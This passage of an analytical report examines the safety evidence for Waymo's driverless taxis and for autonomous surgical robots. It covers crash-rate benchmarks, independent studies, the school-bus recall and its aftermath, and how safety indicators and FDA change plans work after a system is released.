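Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8, the average human drivers would have if they drove that same mix. If the fleet has 3 crashes per million miles, its rate is 7% higher than the unadjusted human average but 38% lower than the adjusted one.

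Nobody reports 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides human drivers' police-reported injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but the share of unreported crashes may differ between cities, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily calculate the correction's margin of error.

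Waymo does not correct its benchmark for human driving for time of day, because the benchmark uses annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark could be too low if the taxis drive more at night than other cars do.

The comparison group is everyone who drives in those areas, careful or not, so the 95% reduction does not mean that Waymo has 95% fewer severe crashes than a careful driver. Waymo chose this group to measure the effect of replacing ordinary traffic. A comparison with careful drivers would require knowing how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which nobody records.

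Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Nearly half of its injury crashes, 88 of about 183, were front-to-rear collisions. These were 48% less common than with human drivers, while injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less common. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

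Counting all crashes regardless of fault still gives a better crash rate, because a car that brakes needlessly can cause someone else to hit it. In August a driver in Denver pushed another car into the back of a stopped Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that the two drivers accused the taxi of stopping for no reason, while Waymo said it had stopped for a pedestrian. Police cited the driver behind for following too closely. An analyst who counted only crashes that were the taxi's fault would have to settle every such dispute.

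The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025. It found significantly lower crash rates than those of human drivers at all three levels of severity. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common, although some had too few crashes to rule out an increase. Kusano oversees safety data research at Waymo, so the company was evaluating its own product, but it publishes the data others need to repeat the study.

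### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a paper that has not yet completed peer review, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report, they removed the automated-car crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported:

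1. They combined duplicate records, which reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 incidents.
2. They removed incidents on private property, incidents that were not really crashes and incidents in which a person was driving. After they also dropped two reports with missing descriptions, 736 remained.
3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted doubtful cases as yes.
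4. They calculated a crash rate for Waymo, the only company that published its driverless mileage.

Of the 736 crashes, 22% passed the third step. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less common.

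The third step is subjective, but the team checked its judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal data. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes that the team judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest, so the judgements were sensible but far from perfect.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this result is based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles. The true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

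In San Francisco, Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix. A likely reason is that the IIHS team did not weight its benchmark by location. The table compares the team's human injury-crash rates with Waymo's.

| Area | IIHS rate per million miles | IIHS rate divided by 0.68 for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
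| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Waymo's benchmark nearly matches the IIHS figure in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it is 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's gives more weight to the crowded streets where its taxis drive. This probably explains most of the difference, though the two benchmarks also cover different years.

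San Francisco accounts for about 33 of the 58 severe crashes expected from human drivers. If Waymo's benchmark for severe crashes there were also 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall to about 35. Waymo's three severe crashes would still be a 91% reduction from that total.

The IIHS team analysed the data independently, but the mileage came from Waymo and the crash reports came from the companies involved. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations, and the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) notes the concern that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. A company would struggle to hide a serious injury that police and hospitals also record, but an outsider would find it much harder to detect an error in the mileage.

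### Insurance claims

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they come from people who want compensation. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. By the rule of three, that absence of injury claims is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.8 per million miles.

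The second study covered 25 million miles and included a comparison with newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo says on its page that the study is still under peer review.

| Comparison group | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| Newer human-driven cars | 86% | 90% |

The comparison with newer cars addresses Koopman and Widen's objection that automatic emergency braking might explain all of a robotaxi's advantage. If Waymo's bodily-injury claim rate was 8% of the average and 10% of the rate for newer cars, then the rate for newer cars was about 20% below average. Better equipment can therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's reduction, unless Waymo's cars have safety features that those newer cars lacked.

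Claims measure harm less directly, because people can be injured without making a claim and can claim for injuries that are hard to verify.

### Freeways and pooled software

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a statistical result. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo started freeway service in 2025 and had already paused it once, in May 2026, before California banned it in November. Waymo pointed out that its cars' recent entries into freeway construction zones caused no injuries or collisions. A crash rate would therefore omit these entries even if it included freeways, and a regulator who relied on crash rates alone would have to wait to act until a car hit a worker.

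The cities in the comparison also have little snow, so neither Waymo's rate nor the human benchmark applies to winter roads.

Waymo combines crashes from every software version it has used without a driver, because splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics. But this means a dangerous update might barely change the overall result. Suppose the newest version had driven 30 million of the 271.3 million miles and had injury crashes at twice the rate of earlier versions. The overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from about 82% to 80%.

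Comparing two editions of the data gives a rough check for such a change. Waymo had about 119 injury crashes in the 170.7 million miles to the end of 2025, or 0.70 per million, and about 64 in the next 100.6 million, or 0.64 per million. These counts could be off by a few crashes because the published percentages are rounded, but they show no sign that injury crashes became more common. The six-month total could still hide a bad update that was in use for only a few weeks.

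### Fatal crashes

Waymo has not yet driven far enough to report a separate death rate. Even with no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate.

By October 2026, three fatal crashes had involved Waymo's cars, all of them empty:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included a Waymo. One person died. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* puts the speed at about 95 mph.
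- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning right and, according to the company, yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove away, as Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the side of a Waymo.

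The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

The national death rate is a poor benchmark for these crashes because it includes freeways and counts deaths, while a fleet operator counts each of its cars involved in a fatal crash. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Teoh and colleagues list 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in two by the end of June, before the Dallas crash.

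Two fatal crashes instead of six is a reduction of two-thirds, but it could be luck. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. If the Dallas crash is included, the fleet would need about 350 million miles in total, without another fatal crash, to meet that standard. At its 2026 pace, it would reach that distance around the end of the year. These figures are rough because the IIHS benchmark isn't weighted by location and doesn't include Dallas.

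Counting only the crashes that were Waymo's fault would not make the evidence much stronger, because human drivers' crashes would have to be counted the same way. If human drivers were at fault in half of their six fatal crashes, Waymo's zero would be compared with three, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing none.

Two of Waymo's three severe crashes were probably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. Among human drivers, only about one severe crash in ten is fatal. Three crashes are too few to show that Waymo's severe crashes are unusually likely to be fatal, but a 95% reduction in severe crashes should not be quoted as a 95% reduction in deaths.

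### When every contact counts as a crash

Companies that operate automated cars report many incidents that a human driver would ignore. NHTSA's 2021 reporting order initially required them to report any physical contact. One company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025 NHTSA set minimum levels of property damage closer to those for police reports, which start at $1,000 in California and Texas. But people leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), while a company risks penalties for leaving one out. Even a light knock can reach the minimum if it damages an expensive sensor.

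Comparing Waymo's crash rate directly with that of human drivers can be misleading. The Los Angeles Times puts Waymo's 2026 rate at just under six reported crashes per million miles, while human drivers have 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles. These figures make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous, even though its injury rate is much lower.

Many people made this mistake with Tesla's robotaxis. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports nine crashes in Austin over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. Jacobs compares that rate, about one crash every 55,000 miles, with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers.

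The human figure is for crashes, but the Tesla figure is for crashed vehicles. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had 3.48 crashed vehicles per million miles on Austin's ordinary roads, or about 1.7 per 500,000 miles. The larger problem is that Tesla's nine reports may include minor contacts.

| Tesla crashes counted | Expected from human drivers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1 | 9 |
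| All nine | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Two, if 22% were police-reportable | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The last row is too uncertain to be an estimate of Tesla's safety. The 22% comes from other companies' cars, mostly under the looser rules before June 2025, so the share among Tesla's crashes could be higher. With only two crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 4. But if all nine crashes were serious enough for a police report, chance could not explain the excess.

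An outsider can't tell which case applies, because Tesla redacted much of its crash descriptions. Each car also carried a safety monitor who could intervene, so the record may understate how often the cars would crash without one. The data are not enough to conclude either that Tesla's cars are as safe as human drivers or that they are nine times as dangerous.

More recent crash counts have a similar problem. Soha (2026) reports eight crashes involving Tesla's two-seat Cybercab in federal data from November 2026. Four were driverless crashes in Austin at less than 5 mph, without injuries. The other four happened outside Austin with a person supervising the car, including one at 53 mph in Philadelphia. The total combines driverless and supervised driving, and we can't calculate a crash rate for either without knowing the miles driven in each.

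A growing fleet will usually have more crashes even if it becomes safer. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. Over the same period, its driverless mileage in Los Angeles rose from about 5 million to nearly 33 million. Crashes tripled while mileage grew more than sixfold, so the number of crashes per mile fell by about half. Some of that drop may be due to the new reporting rules, and the crash counts may include cars with a person at the wheel.

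Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November. That share mainly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet and does not show whether a Waymo is more likely to crash than another company's car.

### Reports about da Vinci

Surgical robots have no equivalent of Waymo's crash page. The main public source is MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports about suspected problems with medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may choose to. Researchers divide the number of reports by an estimate of the number of operations.

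Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 reports of such problems from January 2015 to June 2025, when surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. There were 420.1 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55.2 of injuries and 3.1 of deaths. Surgeons converted to another method in 21.8 operations per 100,000 and abandoned 2.1 per 100,000.

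In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) studied reports from 2000 to 2013 and found 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the United States during that period, so the combined rate was about 88 per 100,000 operations. Hsieh and Huang's figure is about 58, a third lower.

The fall could mean that the robots became safer, but it could also come from changes in reporting. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the overall rate of reports rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013. In 2012 the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instruments, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. Surgeons also began using the robots for different operations.

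MAUDE probably misses most malfunctions. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated a malfunction rate of 0.46% from the database, while studies by individual hospitals had found an average of 3%. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) combined 25 studies with 3.3 million operations and estimated a rate of 1.0%. In Hsieh and Huang's data, everything other than injuries and deaths comes to about 0.36%.

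Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, and a manufacturer can report only what it learns about. If a surgeon replaces a broken instrument and finishes the operation, the hospital may never tell the manufacturer.

The database is even less complete for surgical mistakes. Mullens and colleagues found severe bile duct injuries in 0.72% of robot-assisted gallbladder removals among Medicare inpatients, 13 times Hsieh and Huang's rate for injuries of every kind in all da Vinci operations. Missing reports probably explain most of the gap, because a surgeon who cuts the wrong duct with a working robot has no device problem to report. The Medicare patients were also older and sicker than average, which may explain some of it.

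A report also does not establish that the robot caused the harm. Alemzadeh and colleagues read 86 death reports from 2000 to 2012. Half attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, 12% to the patient's condition and 7% to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The remaining 31% gave too little information to identify a cause. Of 410 injury reports, 62% involved a malfunction. The share among all surgical injuries is probably lower, because people are less likely to report injuries that do not involve the device.

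Unequal reporting complicates comparisons between models too. Hsieh and Huang found that the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, had about 30 times the reported injury rate of the X and Xi models and about six times the reported death rate. A difference that large deserves investigation, but surgeons may use the SP for different operations, and hospitals may report problems with a newer model more readily. Hsieh and Huang recommend registries that follow patients from the time of surgery, which would count injuries whether or not anyone blamed the robot.

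Confusing one denominator with another can produce much larger errors. In *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) repeat Alemzadeh's rate of 83.4 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, then convert it to about 8.3 per 1,000 hours at the surgeon's console. They assume a routine operation takes 2.5 hours, so the rate should be about 0.33 per 1,000 hours, and their figure is 25 times too high. The same table gives injuries as "13.1 per 10,000 reports", but injuries made up 13.1% of reports, or 1,310 per 10,000.

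### The surgeon's part in the record

Millions of da Vinci operations provide some evidence about the hardware of an autonomous robot that uses the same arms, such as how often instruments break or cameras fail. But they don't show whether a learned policy can tell the cystic duct from the bile duct, because a surgeon made that decision every time.

Lawsuits reflect this division of work. Keenan and colleagues reviewed 61 American malpractice cases involving robotic surgery and found that most claims concerned human error, with negligent surgery the most common allegation. These cases don't show how often patients are injured, because many injured patients never sue. An autonomous robot would make the decisions that led to many of these claims, and its errors might differ from a surgeon's.

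Even the safety record of a surgical robot's hardware depends on the surgical team. Paciotti and colleagues estimate that malfunctions occur in 1.0% of operations but injure only 0.01% of patients, so about 99 malfunctions in 100 cause no injury. Some are harmless in themselves, and in others the team notices the fault and replaces the instrument, restarts the system or continues without the robot.

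An autonomous robot would have to notice the fault itself or stop in time for someone else to deal with it. If it prevented injury in only 90% of malfunctions, faulty equipment alone would injure one patient in 1,000, the same rate at which surgeons cause major bile duct injuries in planned operations. This figure excludes injuries caused by mistakes in the robot's control policy.

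## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing a system after release

Developers write a safety case before release, when they can only estimate how the machine will behave in service. After release, they have to check whether its claims still hold, repair the machine if they don't, and restrict or stop it if the repair fails. Waymo had to do this when its taxis began driving past stopped school buses, and the taxis continued to do so after the company had updated every affected car.

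### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has come to harm. Here is one for each machine, with invented thresholds:

| | Driverless taxi | Gallbladder robot |
|---|---|---|
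| Claim | The car waits until a stopped school bus turns off its signals | The robot picks the wrong duct in no more than 3 of 1,000 operations |
| Indicator | Illegal passes per 10,000 encounters with a stopped bus | Wrong choices that the independent checker blocks, per 1,000 operations |
| Threshold | 1 | 3 |
| Source of the count | Car recordings, cameras on buses, traffic tickets | The checker's log, plus surgeons' review of randomly chosen cuts |
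| First response | Keep the cars away from school bus routes | Require a surgeon's approval for every cut |

The count should not rely only on the machine's own records. A car that fails to recognise a bus's signals will not record that it ignored them. If a surgical robot's checker breaks, it will not block unsafe cuts, so a sudden fall in blocked cuts should be investigated just as a rise would be.

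The threshold also has to allow for chance. A robot that picks the wrong duct in an average of 3 in 1,000 operations will do so more than three times in about 35% of batches of 1,000. Its developer might investigate after four wrong choices in a batch and stop autonomous cutting after seven. If the limit is 3 in 1,000, a robot at the limit would reach seven in about 3% of batches, and one at twice the limit would do so in about 39%.

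When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer should:

1. Review the recordings to confirm what happened.
2. Restrict operation at once if the next event could kill someone.
3. Find the cause, and search older recordings for similar events.
4. Repair the fault, and test the repair on those events and on new variations.
5. Keep counting, and lift the restriction only when the new count supports the claim.

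The last step can take a long time. By the rule of three, a taxi fleet would need 30,000 encounters with stopped buses without an illegal pass to show that its rate of illegal passes was below the threshold in the table.

### How long a doubled rate can go unnoticed

Suppose an update doubles the rate of a rare failure, and the developer wants at least an 80% chance of detecting the change and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. If failures follow a Poisson distribution, the smallest fixed test that meets both requirements covers enough operation to produce an average of about 9.1 failures at the normal rate, and the developer raises the alarm if there are 15 or more. At the doubled rate, the average is 18.2.

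With 200 million miles or 6,000 operations a year, the waiting times are:

| Event | Normal rate | Operation needed | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, at the hypothetical taxi target | 0.3 per 100 million miles | 3 billion miles | 15 years |
| Serious-injury or fatal crash, at Waymo's rate | 1.1 per 100 million miles | 820 million miles | 4 years |
| Crash with any injury, at Waymo's rate | 67 per 100 million miles | 13.5 million miles | 3.5 weeks |
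| Robot cuts the wrong duct | 3 per 10,000 operations | 30,000 operations | 5 years |
| Robot picks the wrong duct | 3 per 1,000 operations | 3,000 operations | 6 months |

Over the 15 years in the first row, a fleet with the doubled rate would kill about 18 people instead of nine.

Updating the odds after every event is somewhat faster. Each wrong cut doubles the odds that the rate has doubled, and the odds are divided by 2.72 over each period in which one wrong cut would normally be expected. If the rate has doubled, odds that start even take about 26,000 operations on average to reach 20 to 1. This shortens the wait by several months, to a little more than four years.

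Counting the robot's wrong choices is ten times faster than counting wrong cuts, but it can miss a fault in the checker. If an update made the checker let through twice the share of wrong choices, injuries would double while the count of wrong choices stayed the same. The checker therefore needs its own indicator, such as the share of staged mistakes it blocks each week.

Developers can notice a new fault much sooner. If a fleet normally passes a stopped school bus once every ten months on average, the chance of two or more passes in one month is about 0.5%, so seeing that many would suggest a new fault.

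### How an update sent taxis past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars used to give way to school buses both for this reason and because a software feature keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains how that feature became dangerous.

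On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a software version that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The new version could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature that moves a car out of another vehicle's way already existed, but a change elsewhere in the software altered when it took effect. Miles driven on one version are therefore uncertain evidence about how the next will behave.

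On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. News coverage showed a worse one in Atlanta the same day. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. It continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought other incidents were very likely to have occurred.

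FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the school district had heard nothing from its bus drivers and discovered the violations only when the Atlanta report led it to review video from its bus cameras. In a letter that November, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road.

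Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next regular update, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. By the end of the installation, eight weeks had passed since the first known event, and the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time at the pace NHTSA described.

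On 24 November Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to file a recall. The company filed it for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, by which time all of them already had the new software. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Because there were no collisions, the fault had no effect on Waymo's crash record, just like the later entries into freeway construction zones.

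### The passes that followed the fix

Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations it had documented came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The delay can't explain violations in the new year, however, and by 23 January 2026 the district had documented 23 in total, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB had opened its own investigation.

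The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these incidents in detail. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, one of them directly behind the taxi.

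This failure differed from the one in the recall. Waymo had corrected software that gave too much weight to keeping out of a bus's way, but in this case the car waited correctly until a human assistant told it that it didn't need to. The November correction could have passed all its tests without revealing this problem, because whether the car waited for a school bus also depended on the assistant's answer. A safer design might keep the car stopped while its own cameras detected a flashing light or a stop arm, whatever the assistant replied. If the camera evidence was unclear, it could require a second person to agree before the car moved.

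One incident isn't enough to tell how many of the other passes involved a wrong answer. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA says that most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo had reported the remedy complete. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) gives the query's number as RQ26006 and adds that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential.

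Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cars passed 20 buses in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 25 in the 35 school weeks after it. Most of the incidents would have followed the fix, although the weekly rate had fallen by 68%. NHTSA's statement could therefore be true if the fix greatly reduced the incidents, but not if it eliminated them.

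Austin's figures also suggest that the fix probably helped. The district's count of violations rose from 19 in late November to 23 on 23 January, a period with about six weeks of school. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been about nine more violations instead of four. If the rate had not changed, four or fewer would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

### Waymo's answer

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers at this task (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall filing gives neither that rate nor the rate for Waymo's cars.

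Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin, or nearly 200 per school week. Waymo's four in six weeks were about one in 300 of the total for that period. Its taxis did better than the human average only if they made up more than one in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. That share seems high for a taxi fleet in a large city, but only a count of encounters could settle the question.

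When NHTSA opened the recall query, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is better evidence than Peña's claim, because Austin had about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and the opening of the query. At the winter rate, the cars would have committed about 13 violations in that time, so a count of zero would be very unlikely unless they had improved again. But a citation requires someone to review the video and issue a ticket, and Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the original fault when the district alone had recorded 19 passes. NHTSA would need the video, or Waymo's own recordings, to check that the passes had also stopped.

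Waymo also said it favoured further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. For a faulty airbag, the share of cars repaired is a useful measure of a recall's progress, because the new part usually works. But Waymo had repaired 100% of its cars before it filed the recall, and that figure did not show whether the repair was sufficient.

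### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB opened its school-bus investigation, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The collision happened during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The child had minor injuries.

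The NTSB's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), describe a queue of five vehicles at a junction. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead. The taxi, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

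Waymo said in a blog post that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's fast reaction spared her a much more serious injury.

That comparison covers how the car reacted, but not whether 17 mph was a suitable speed. For equally hard braking over a given distance, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces it by 17² − 6², or 253, so a car that began braking equally hard at the same point would have stopped before reaching her if its starting speed had been below √253, or about 15.9 mph. By Waymo's figures, driving little more than 1 mph slower could therefore have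 prevented the collision. This is a rough calculation, and a slower car would also have arrived a moment later, when the girl was somewhere else.

NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its taxis to behave there, and what the taxi did after the impact. The NTSB's preliminary findings did not include a probable cause. A suitable safety performance indicator (SPI) would be the taxi's speed past queues of stopped cars near schools at drop-off time, which Waymo could measure every day without waiting for another collision.

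### Restricting service

Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when students travel to and from school. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its software fixes sufficient.

Waymo could argue that a suspension would endanger children, since human drivers would replace its taxis. Peña said Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. But the company had options short of suspending service for eight hours a day. It could have kept the taxis off streets with bus stops during those hours, or made them wait for every stopped school bus without letting an assistant give them permission to pass. Either restriction would have slowed some trips but removed most of the danger while Waymo collected evidence that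 the fix worked.

Waymo did restrict its service in response to other faults. It made operational changes on 20 April 2026 as the interim remedy in a recall of 3,791 vehicles. In June it recalled 3,871 because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA (2026) recorded that Waymo had limited operations while it developed a remedy. Yet its taxis had returned to the freeways before the November incidents that led to California's ban. When a developer imposes a restriction, it should therefore decide what evidence it will require to lift it, before lost business begins to influence the decision.

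Stopping the use of an autonomous system is easier in surgery than in driving, at least between operations, because a hospital could switch off autonomous cutting and let a surgeon control the same robotic arms. Knowing when to do this is difficult, because no outside camera records every gallbladder removal the way cameras on Austin's buses record traffic.

### Injury reports after a surgical system gained AI

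The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The surgeon does all the cutting, so the system isn't an autonomous robot, but it can mislead the surgeon. Its original maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system.

According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (Reuters, 2026), the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Between the change and late 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which described injuries to at least 10 people. Many of these reports alleged that the system had shown an instrument in the wrong place. Two patients had strokes after damage to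 an artery.

These reports are unconfirmed and, like the da Vinci reports, do not establish cause. They also omit the total number of operations performed with TruDi. The annual number of reports rose roughly ninefold, from 2.7 (eight in three years) to about 25 (100 in about four years). If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation did not change.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there was no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury as a cause. The reports are limited in this way, so the company can't use them to show that the change was safe either. Counting the operations done with each software version and checking the displayed position against the true one would be far more informative, but only the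 manufacturer and the hospitals could collect these data.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalled devices were more likely to have reached the market without clinical testing. Tested and untested devices may differ in other ways, so the study can't show that clinical tests would have prevented the recalls. It is also weak evidence about surgical robots, because most of the 950 devices analyse medical images. Still, the number of early recalls suggests that devices need the closest monitoring in their first year of use.

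### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a company may update a driverless car's software without federal approval, and NHTSA acts if a defect appears. The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor cars in service and report safety events. Medical devices are checked earlier, because a manufacturer must normally make a new FDA submission before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

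For software that its maker expects to retrain, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for making them, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the changes might affect one another.

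Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. Any other significant change needs a new review.

A plan for the gallbladder robot might allow its maker to retrain the policy on new recordings so that it places clips more accurately, but exclude changes to the independent checker or to the kinds of patient the robot may operate on. After each retraining, the new version would have to choose the correct duct in a set of difficult recordings that the developers had never seen.

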